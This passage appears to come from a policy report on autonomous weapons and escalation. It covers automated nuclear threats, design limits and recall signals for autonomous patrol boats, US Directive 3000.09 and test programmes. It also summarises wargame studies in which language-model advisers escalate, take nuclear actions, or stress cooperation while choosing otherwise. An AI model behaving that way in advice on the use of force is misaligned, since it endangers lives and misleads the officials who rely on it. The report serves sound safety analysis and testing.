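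Confidence in a second strike only partly explains whether a state automates its nuclear forces. China is building more nuclear weapons and improving its early warning, probably in part because it fears American conventional weapons, but there is no public sign that it has automated launch decisions. A worried state can protect its arsenal in other ways if it can afford them. Russia has a large arsenal that experts expect to survive a first strike, yet it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. He also thinks that autocrats may like machines because soldiers can disobey.

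American and Chinese practice looks cautious, though outsiders can't see much of it. Saalman finds that American nuclear forces use AI mostly for work such as maintenance, testing and simulation. In March 2025 the general in charge of those forces repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop, but said his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. Software could therefore still shape what a president sees. The administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the policy is changing.

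China publishes less. In 2024 it issued a statement with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, but in its November 2025 white paper it went back to promising human control of "relevant weapon systems", without specifying nuclear ones. Saalman also points out that American rules require human "control" for nuclear weapons but only human "judgement" for conventional ones, so it is unclear which standard should apply to a bomber that can carry either.

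### Do automated nuclear threats work?

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival. Threats against a nuclear power are hard to make convincing because carrying them out would invite retaliation. A machine would carry out the threat despite that risk, unless somebody programmed it to take the risk into account. Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

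Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three British experiments. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then one that explicitly threatened a nuclear attack. In one version of that threat, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to carry it out, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, and members of parliament (MPs) read both.

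| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat | Expected chance of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, strongest wording | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, milder wording | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

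The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin. The MPs are the most relevant group because they are closest to real decisions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent under both threats, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an AI system, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

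Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored a vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so if NATO ignored an explicit nuclear threat. Explicit threats also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, so a state that made one might face a better-armed rival.

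These results complicate Horowitz's argument about confidence, because even a state with a secure arsenal might automate its threats to gain leverage. But participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would find as hard to prove as the setting on an autonomous ship. Perimeter was secret, so it couldn't have deterred an American president who didn't know it existed.

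## What can designers build in to limit escalation?

Designers can make an autonomous weapon slower to start a fight, less able to enlarge one, and easier for people to stop. Most of these measures are easy to accept on an uncrewed boat, which has no crew to lose if it waits too long, but each gives a rival something to exploit. The United States already requires some of them, such as limits on time and area. Others, such as a limit on how strongly a weapon may respond, have no published test. A commander under pressure may also be able to switch these measures off.

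### Limits on area, time, targets and shots

The simplest limits are a boundary on the chart, a time limit, a list of permitted targets and a maximum number of shots. Patrol boat B might stay on its own side of a line for 12 hours, fire only at armed boats, and fire no more than 50 rounds before a person authorises more. These limits don't prevent a mistaken first shot, but they make a fight less likely to spread by keeping the boat from chasing its opponent into a harbour or firing on a coastguard ship that comes to help.

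The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more operator input before continuing. The directive sets no maximum number of shots.

The rival can exploit any limit it discovers. It can fire from just beyond the line, where boat B is not allowed to follow. It can send a cheap decoy to use up the 50 rounds before the real attack, or arm a vessel that looks like a fishing boat and so isn't on the target list.

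### More evidence before firing first

A weapon can also demand stronger evidence to start a fight than to defend itself in one. Let *W* be the harm done by firing at a harmless boat, *L* the harm done by holding fire when the attack is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Firing does less harm on average only if:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

Suppose we measure harm in lost boats. Holding fire during a real attack means losing one boat, so *L* is 1. If a mistaken first shot would cause an incident as bad as losing nine boats, *W* is 9, and boat B should be more than 90 per cent sure before it fires. Once both boats are shooting, another mistaken burst does less additional harm. If that lowers *W* to 1, boat B only needs to be more than 50 per cent sure.

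The same formula shows why an uncrewed boat can wait for more certainty before firing first. If boat B had a crew whose deaths would be as bad as losing 36 boats, the threshold for a first shot would fall from 90 to 20 per cent.

Software may estimate probabilities poorly, so a rule based on the kind of evidence might work better. American rules of engagement let forces defend themselves against a hostile act, such as gunfire, or against hostile intent, which somebody has to infer. A designer could let boat B respond to a hostile act on its own but leave judgements about intent to a person. Boat B would then never fire on its own because of a swerve. The drawback is that a rival who wants a fight can approach without shooting and then fire first from close range.

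### Replies no stronger than the attack

A designer can set a boat to return less force than it receives, so that an exchange dies down. The setting has to allow for sensors that overestimate incoming fire. If they overestimate it by half, as in the earlier example where 0.8 became 1.2, the setting should be below 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

The rival's ratio matters too, but the limit on shots works whatever the rival does, so designers should use the two measures together. The rule also has to cover the type of weapon, since a single missile fired in reply to a burst of gunfire might count as fewer rounds and still look like a major escalation.

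A boat that always responds with less force than was used against it will probably lose to an equally capable boat that doesn't. A rival could also open with its heaviest attack, knowing that boat B couldn't deliver most of its reply if the attack disabled it. The most restrained reply is to shoot down the incoming missile and leave the launcher alone, but small boats may not have room for the defences this requires.

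### The patrol boats with three measures added

Suppose boat B now does not fire until it detects gunfire, replies with half the number of rounds it estimates it received, and withdraws once it has fired 50 rounds without a person's approval. As before, there is one reply every 2 seconds, and the duty officer takes 90 seconds to judge the situation.

If the evidence rule works, boat A swerves, boat B moves away, and nobody fires. But suppose boat B mistakes sun glint on the water for a muzzle flash and fires 10 rounds. Both boats still overestimate incoming fire by half, so boat B's real ratio is 0.75, and boat A's is 1.2 unless its owner has added the same measures.

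| What happens | Total rounds fired | When the firing stops |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, boat B fires at the swerve | 2,000 | After 40 seconds, with both boats empty |
| Boat B's evidence rule works | 0 | It never starts |
| The evidence rule fails, and only boat B has the other two measures | 110 | After 26 seconds |
| The evidence rule fails, and both boats have the other two measures | 37 | After 16 seconds |

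In the third row, the exchange shrinks slowly (0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9) until boat B reaches its limit of 50 rounds. If boat A replied at 1.5, the exchange would grow, but boat B would still stop at that limit. By the time the duty officer understands what happened, the firing has been over for a minute, boat B is moving away, and somebody can phone the other side.

These figures assume that boat A fires only in reply. If it is instead programmed to destroy an opponent that has stopped firing, the limit leaves boat B unable to fire back until the officer decides.

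### When restraint loses the boat

Now suppose the attack is real. The rival drops a net in the water and sends boat A swerving around it. Boat A then fires 200 rounds at boat B from 200 metres. Boat B isn't allowed to fire until it detects gunfire, and the first burst wrecks its gun. It sinks without firing a shot, but it might have survived if it had fired when boat A swerved.

That can still be worthwhile. If boat B sees 100 such swerves a year and one is an attack, firing every time would save it once but also mean shooting at 99 harmless vessels.

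Holding fire is a much worse trade-off if the whole fleet follows the same rule and the rival knows it. The rival could position an attacker beside each of 50 patrol boats and sink them all in the same minute. The rule would then give the rival a reason to strike first, which crisis stability is supposed to remove. The owner can reduce this danger by keeping most of the fleet out of reach, or by having boats back away well before anything gets within 200 metres. The owner would also need a different rule for a boat that guards a crewed ship, because people could die if that boat held fire.

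### Human approval at political thresholds

Human approval is better reserved for steps that would change how the rival government sees the conflict. For the patrol boats, these might be the first shot, the first shot at a vessel with people aboard, the switch from guns to missiles, and any attack on the coast. Nobody can approve each shot when there is a reply every 2 seconds, and doing so would add little, since an officer who approves the thirtieth burst is only repeating the decision made at the first.

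With such a list, NATO's planners might have reconsidered using cruise missiles in 1995. Software that picks the most effective weapon for each target would repeat their mistake unless someone had marked that weapon as a threshold. But a list can include only the thresholds its writers know about, and American leaders in 1950 would probably have left out the 38th parallel.

The weapon also has to wait, possibly at the worst moment. A rival that knows the list can put a few sailors on an otherwise uncrewed boat, move its launchers ashore, or jam the link just when boat B needs approval.

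American policy requires less than this. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. No one has to approve its actions at later thresholds. Future policy may require even less. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A person who only monitors a weapon must notice that it is about to cross a threshold and stop it in time.

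### Jamming and recall

Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. The obvious choices all have drawbacks:

| When contact is lost | Cost to the owner | What the rival can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position and fire only in self-defence | The boat is an easy target and can't help others | Jam it, then surround or seize it |
| Withdraw to a set point | Nobody guards the patrol area | Clear disputed water with a jammer, without firing a shot |
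| Continue the mission | Nobody can stop a mistake | Jam it, then provoke it into an attack that looks like aggression |

Withdrawal is probably the safest choice in peacetime, when losing control of a patrol area for a day matters less than a mistaken attack. It is a poor choice in a war against a rival that jams constantly, because the boats would keep withdrawing.

A compromise is to let a weapon that has lost contact with its operator finish an attack that a person has already approved, but not choose a new target. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required this of weapons on uncrewed vehicles when a person had to approve their targets. The 2023 version has no explicit rule for lost contact and mentions it only as a possible cause of failure, although a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous.

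Some weapons can already keep operating without a link to their operators. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, that could pursue a selected target after losing contact. The drones Ukraine sent to attack Russian air bases in June 2025 could adjust their routes without a signal and rank targets by themselves, but operators had picked the final groups of targets.

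Jamming can also block an order to stop. One answer is to reverse the logic, so that the boat may attack only while it keeps receiving permission. Suppose headquarters sends a signal every 5 seconds, and the boat ceases fire after missing three in a row. It can then fight for at most 15 seconds after losing contact, enough time for about seven replies between the two boats. If each signal has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost, the boat will stop for no good reason about once every two months. (Real interference comes in bursts, so false stops would be more common.)

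This makes recall much more reliable, but it also lets anyone with a good enough jammer disarm the boat. A rival that could forge the signals could go further and stop a whole fleet, or keep a boat firing after its owner had tried to recall it. The White House memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A recall system must therefore belong to the military, not the supplier, but nobody can promise that an adversary will never find a way in.

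### Keeping nuclear systems out of the fight

A state can do two things to reduce the danger of an attack on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. It can put its own nuclear warning and communications on separate satellites and networks, so that a rival can attack its conventional forces without seeming to threaten its deterrent. It can also program its weapons not to strike anything on a list of the rival's known nuclear systems unless a senior leader approves. Under that rule, the swarms over Kaliningrad in Laird's scenario would not strike some of the command posts.

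Separate satellites are very expensive, and they show a rival which ones to attack if it wants to disarm its opponent. A list of protected targets spares shared networks that also help the rival fight the conventional war. Worse, it gives the rival a reason to move ordinary command posts into nuclear bunkers. The list would also have gaps, because governments don't publish which systems support their nuclear forces.

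Keeping AI out of launch decisions is a separate measure that is much easier to write into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft leaves out another bill's proposal to ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. It also wouldn't address conventional drone strikes on early-warning radars.

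### Behaviour that looks defensive

A boat can make its intentions easier to read by keeping its distance, pointing its gun away from other vessels, and turning away after it has fired. It could also broadcast that it is withdrawing, though a broadcast is easy to fake. Turning away is more convincing because an attacker that did so would lose its advantage. This could interrupt the exchange where each boat treats the other's every movement as more evidence of an attack.

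The boat would give up good firing positions and become more predictable. A rival could learn how close it can come before boat B retreats, and push the boat back a little each day. The rival could also copy the defensive behaviour to get an attacker close. After one such trick, commanders would have little reason to trust the signal again.

### Records of what happened

Records can help leaders avoid a second exchange of fire, though they can't prevent the first. A recorder that improved on the patrol boats' logs would keep the raw pictures and radar data from the minute before the first shot, along with the software's classification, its confidence, and the settings in use. It would need to survive the boat's sinking or send the data ashore first.

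The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit. The Senate draft would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would set up a central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter most for limiting escalation, because a navy might see a hundred swerves misread as attacks before one leads to shooting.

Leaders may be unable to use the best evidence, because showing raw sensor data to a rival reveals how well the sensors work, and the rival may call the data fake. A rival could also recover the recorder from a captured boat and learn what makes the software fire.

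A rival might stage an incident to embarrass the weapon's owner. In June 2026, Senator Gallego's office (2026) published questions to Hegseth, including whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts to cause or exploit autonomous-weapon incidents to undermine American access to foreign bases. Without a good record of what happened, the United States would find it hard to show its allies that someone had staged the incident.

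### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive aims to prevent *unintended engagements*, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. If boat B mistakes a ferry for a warship and fires, the engagement is unintended. If its commander has set it to fire on any rival boat that approaches bow-first, and it fires on one, the engagement is intended, even if it leads to a war the commander didn't intend. The directive therefore covers many causes of accidental escalation but doesn't cover inadvertent escalation, and it never mentions escalation.

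The 2012 version of the directive also warned of "loss of control" to unauthorised parties. The current version refers instead to unauthorised parties interfering with a system, and requires protection against tampering and hacking in proportion to the harm that could result. Weapons must go through realistic tests against opponents that adapt. The directive accepts some risk. It asks that unintended engagements be kept to an acceptable level, and says this doesn't mean that a weapon must never fire.

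Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking equipment. Boat B, defending itself against boat A, seems to fit this description, so it could enter service without a senior review.

The exception depends on supervision that works. An operator must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, and an officer who needs 90 seconds can't do that if both boats run out of ammunition after 40 seconds. A 50-round limit would make it much easier to argue that boat B qualifies. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, so it doesn't cover an automated program that strikes back at a foreign server.

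The update the White House ordered on 5 June was due by 3 September, with annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public report of a replacement, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rushed revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use human judgement.

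Congress may set its own rules. The Senate draft, which largely follows Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would write the directive's review process into law and require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include such protections in the final bill.

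### A test based on behaviour

Labels such as "semi-autonomous" don't describe how a weapon behaves, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets both of these criteria:

- It needs modern AI methods, such as neural networks, to function, and those methods bring risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
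- Its AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

In their main example of escalation, an AI-powered weapon patrols a border to keep soldiers out of danger. The other side fires warning shots. The weapon interprets them as an attack and either returns fire or recommends it. A rule against firing until there is gunfire wouldn't prevent this, because warning shots are gunfire. Boat B would also need to determine whether the shots were heading towards it, or wait until it was hit.

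Because the criteria include recommendations, they cover the case in which a computer program on shore predicts an attack and a duty officer fires. The American definitions treat that as an ordinary human decision. The criteria also exclude older weapons, such as the Harpy, whose simple tracking Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider predictable.

That second choice creates a gap, because a boat with a simple rule to fire on anything approaching bow-first contains no modern AI and so fails the first criterion, but it could start the same war. The booksellers' pricing programs were just as simple. How a weapon responds to another weapon seems to matter more for escalation between rivals than whether it uses a neural network.

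Simmons-Edler and colleagues mostly recommend better testing and monitoring after a system enters service. They criticize the American directive for requiring a new review after a substantial change without defining "substantial", a serious omission for software that developers may retrain every week. They also want outright bans on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and on AI that gives orders to soldiers.

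### British and Chinese rules

Britain's 2024 guidance on military AI is more specific than the American directive in some ways. It proposes certificates for operators, audits by third parties, and a ban on handing certain decisions to machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it a stronger foundation, but it isn't binding, and it doesn't settle how to define limits related to escalation.

China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The closest thing is a paper it submitted to UN talks in 2022, which proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal and indiscriminate, operate without any human control, be impossible to stop once started, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that criteria this extreme exclude most weapons now in service. A boat with a working recall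 signal would also fall outside the ban. An American planner can't use the paper to predict what a Chinese boat will do when it loses contact.

### Which measures already exist?

Much of what designers could do to limit escalation exists only as a proposal:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | Required for American autonomous weapons |
| A way for operators to end an attack | Part of the American definition of an operator-supervised weapon |
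| Returning to a set point after losing contact | Common on remotely piloted aircraft |
| Finishing an approved attack after losing contact | In service on some attack drones |
| Records of how software chose a target | Audits possible under the directive; detailed records only in the Senate draft |
| A human decision to launch nuclear weapons | American policy; a law only if Congress passes one |
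| A maximum number of shots before approval | Proposal, no published test |
| Stronger evidence for a first shot than for a reply | Familiar to human commanders; no published test in software |
| Replies weaker than the attack | Proposal, no published test |
| Approval at political thresholds in a conventional fight | Proposal, no published test |
| Movements that signal defence | Proposal, no published test |

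A weapon may fail to meet a written requirement. In the October survey by congressional auditors, four of the ten project officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

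### Who chooses the settings?

Designers control the software, but commanders choose its settings, often under pressure. Boat B's 50-round limit may be a menu setting. A commander who has lost three boats in a week could raise it to 1,000 and let the boats fire at anything that comes close. Commanders might loosen settings even before losing a boat, as players in RAND's 2020 wargame did to show resolve.

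The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, but they can choose any setting within the approved range without new permission. If the military need is urgent, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The Pentagon also plans to let regional commanders choose their own mix of autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Although that plan covers the choice of machines rather than their settings, each new mix creates combinations of settings that designers may never have considered.

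Fixed limits would solve this problem and create others. Designers can choose them calmly, years before a crisis, and a frightened commander can't remove them. But designers don't know the local waters, and a rival that discovers a fixed limit can exploit it on every boat in the fleet. The directive also requires weapon software that people can reprogram quickly to correct mistakes, and anyone who can reprogram it can also delete a limit.

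Hardware is harder to change than software settings. A boat that carries only 50 rounds can't fire more than that, and a small fuel tank keeps it close to home. Such a boat would suit peacetime patrols of disputed water but would be nearly useless in a war, so its owner would need a second kind of boat for wartime.

For software, a reasonable compromise is to fix a few limits and let commanders adjust the rest within a range. The fixed limits could cover attacks on nuclear command systems and the first shot at a crewed ship. Anyone on watch should be able to tighten a setting easily, but loosening one should require two people and leave a record. The looser setting should expire after 12 hours unless renewed, because otherwise a change made for one emergency may still be in force months later.

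Existing rules cover part of this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the Pentagon has required a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code since 8 September 2026. That rule doesn't apply when a commander picks a different number from a menu, because no code changes. CNAS (2021) proposed seven principles for using autonomous functions in combat, to complement the directive's rules.

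No design can restrain a government that has decided to fight, since it can order new software. Built-in limits are most useful in an unexpected clash, when nobody has chosen war and the boats still have their peacetime settings. The objection about commanders is strongest in a crisis short of war, when they have good reasons to loosen the settings and a mistaken shot would do the most harm. Permission to loosen them should then come from the leaders who would have to explain the shot to the rival, even though asking them takes longer.

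## How can escalation be tested before a system is fielded?

Testers can measure how often a weapon fires without provocation, how strongly it responds to an attack and how quickly people can stop it. To do so, they have to run it against other systems and with its real operators, which ordinary weapons tests mostly don't do. Good tests can reveal dangerous combinations before a rival does, but they can't show that a weapon is safe against a kind of opponent the testers didn't think of.

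### What ordinary tests miss

A year on a test range can show that boat B identifies armed boats correctly, hits its targets and keeps working under jamming. It can't show how boat B will interact with boat A, how the two fleets would react to a shot, or how the two governments would interpret the logs.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires tests against opponents that adapt, which the department describes as adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", meaning that they are trying to defeat the weapon. An autonomous boat could identify every decoy in these tests and still, once fielded, start a fight with a neighbour that was only nervous.

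The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives testers more detailed advice. Its methods include adversarial testing, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and exercises that mix real vehicles with simulated ones. The department concedes that software with hidden workings leads to "unknown performance in untested scenarios", and that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together aren't yet mature. The guidebook's table of contents doesn't mention escalation. The guidebook also excludes software that only advises people, so AI advisers need separate tests.

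Civilian developers have a similar gap. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that companies test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They give several reasons why results from a single system may not carry over:

- A system can do well with partners like itself and badly with hostile or unfamiliar ones.
- Faults that are tolerable in one system can compound when other systems react to them.
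- A small change in one part can abruptly change how the whole group behaves.

In the patrol-boat example, a slightly stronger reply from one boat turned a shrinking exchange into a growing one. Testers who tried only restrained opponents would see every exchange die down and never find the point at which exchanges start to escalate.

Some differences between models also appear only over time. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of identical language models played a game that rewarded cooperation, and later generations inherited the most successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 groups started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 per cent. Most research of this kind uses small, abstract games, so testers can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how often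 a weapon would fail.

### A test programme for the patrol boats

Cheap tests should come first, because they can find faults that would waste an expensive one. For boat B, the programme might run like this:

1. *Simulated encounters.* Engineers run boat B's software against many versions of boat A, some cautious, some aggressive and some with bad sensors, and against a copy of boat B itself. At least one opponent learns from each encounter and searches for behaviour that makes boat B fire.
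2. *Ambiguous and deceptive signals.* Opponents swerve around nets, fire warning shots, pause in the middle of a fight and imitate fishing boats. Some of the attacks are real, so a boat that never fires can't pass.
3. *Broken communications.* Testers delay, jam and forge messages, including the order to stop.
4. *Trials at sea.* Real boats with harmless ammunition repeat a sample of the simulated encounters. If the results differ, engineers correct the simulator and repeat the earlier tests.
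5. *Human operators.* Officers supervise several boats at the end of a long watch, after hours in which nothing has happened. Nobody warns them when a mistaken shot is coming.
6. *Wargames with political leaders.* Serving or former officials receive the two boats' contradictory logs and have to decide, against a clock, whether to retaliate.

Games can also show designers how people will use a system. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game so that American and Russian ground forces could use robotic vehicles and jam them. The players often used the robots as bait. A patrol boat used that way would meet far more gunfire than its designers had planned for, so the simulated encounters should include that role. Operators and engineers played together, and in their discussions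 they identified weaknesses that would probably need fixing before commanders accepted the vehicles.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) stresses plausible limits and meaningful choices in games, and warns that the level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgement players exercise. A damage report in the leaders' game should therefore describe a ship and its crew, not "one unit lost". The logs should come from actual test runs, since the weapons in RAND's 2020 wargame were imaginary.

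### What to measure

A system can score well on almost any single measure for the wrong reason, so testers need several:

| Outcome | How to measure it | How a bad system could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked first shots | Share of encounters without an attack in which the boat fires | It never fires at all |
| Strength of reply | Rounds fired in reply, divided by rounds that really came in | The attack sinks it before it can reply |
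| Time to human awareness | Seconds from the first shot until an officer can correctly explain what happened | The test includes only simple incidents |
| Success in stopping | Share of stop orders that end the firing within a set time, with and without jamming | The exchange was already dying down |
| Handover to people | Share of political thresholds at which the boat waits for approval | It asks about everything, and officers stop reading |
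| Losses | Boats and people lost when the attack is real | It fires at everything early |

The second measure has to use the actual incoming fire, because a boat whose sensors overestimate that fire by half will look restrained in its own records. Testers can measure the fire accurately because they control the opponent and know what it did and why, which nobody would know in a real clash.

Averages can hide the cases that matter most. An officer who needs 90 seconds on average might need five minutes on a bad night, so the results should include the slowest tenth of responses. The owner should also set the pass marks before the tests begin, because a team that is already behind schedule will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

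### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose boat B fires without provocation with probability *p* in each encounter. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without doing so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

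| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at sea for one pair of boats, at 30 minutes a trial without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 17 years |

Showing that boat B fails less than once in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to about 47,000. Most of the evidence has to come from simulation. A thousand computers simulating encounters in real time could finish 30,000 in 15 hours.

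Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If each of 50 patrol boats encounters 99 harmless swerves a year, that rate gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one unprovoked shot every year. Cutting the chance to 5 per cent would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, and demonstrating that rate would take nearly 300,000 trials without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the mix of opponents tested. Suppose 29,900 of the trials use cautious opponents and 100 use deceptive ones. A clean record then shows only that boat B fails against deceptive opponents less than 3 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 1 per cent and a tenth of real opponents are deceptive, boat B will fail on average at least once in 1,000 encounters, ten times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out.

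A rival won't choose its behaviour at random. If it finds the one manoeuvre in a million that makes boat B fire, it can repeat that manoeuvre every day. Testers should therefore pay a separate team to search for such failures, and report how long the team took to find one. They also have to start counting again after any update that could change the boat's behaviour, which is practical in a simulator but not at sea.

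According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The arithmetic supports this claim for rare failures against unknown opponents. Showing that a model fails often is much easier, and tests that can do this are still worth running.

### Can simple changes make AI advisers less aggressive?

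In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested changes that an officer with no technical training could make. They reused Rivera and colleagues' wargame of eight imaginary nations, starting from the neutral scenario. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard test because they expected it to escalate readily.

One change was to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Another added a summary of about 50 words on how escalation happens, drawn from a RAND review. The other two told the model to write private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions or specifically about de-escalation. Each version ran ten times:

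| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Thoughts about balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation instruction and the lowest temperature also cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent. Some escalation remained in every version. By the last day the score still reached 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction, compared with 11.1 without it.

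Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's aggression can be changed, but they are weaker evidence that it is under control. The original version produced about six nuclear actions over its ten games, and the de-escalation version produced none. Ten games without a nuclear attack are still compatible with an attack in up to 26 per cent of games.

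The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a model that surrendered every time would have appeared to perform very well. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is restrained.

If one sentence can make a model less escalatory, another can presumably make it more escalatory. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland and reported that all eight became more escalatory when the scenario was framed around coercion, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory of them. An AI adviser that passes a test with a calmly worded briefing should therefore have to pass it again with an angrily worded one.

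Changing the situation may work as well as changing the model. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a simple security dilemma. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends at the first attack. A player does best by attacking a rival that does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it does nothing while its rival attacks.

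| Version of the game (80 games each) | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are exactly 10 rounds, no messages | 100% |

A player could promise peace in a message and attack anyway, but the messages still prevented about a third of the wars. The models were playing states rather than advising them, and the rules made a surprise attack the best possible outcome. Chupilkin doesn't claim that real governments would behave this way. Testers should run each scenario with and without an open channel to the rival. They should also run it with and without a deadline, because deadlines changed the models' behaviour in Payne's games.

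Testers need several rounds of a simulated crisis to judge an AI adviser, because its early choices may not predict its later ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did at the start but diverged from them in later rounds. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation throughout, so testers should give more weight to what an adviser recommends than to how reasonable it sounds.

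To find out why a model's recommendation changes, testers need to vary one factor at a time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the prompt's language. Every model gets the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis and makes only the final decision. The same method would also work for testing the effect of a deadline, a missing sensor or a rival's apology. Testers would still need to repeat each version and shuffle the order of the answers, as in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

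An adviser should also recognise when to leave a decision to a person, which *Act or Escalate?* (2026) calls "escalating". The paper found that models differ greatly in how readily they do this, and that neither their size nor their design predicts it. Giving a model time to reason and telling it how serious mistakes would be brought its choices close to the best possible, and further training improved them again. However, the tasks were simple predictions with two possible outcomes, and nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a mistaken strike.

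### When a test reaches the real world

A test can itself cause an incident. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, which then showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

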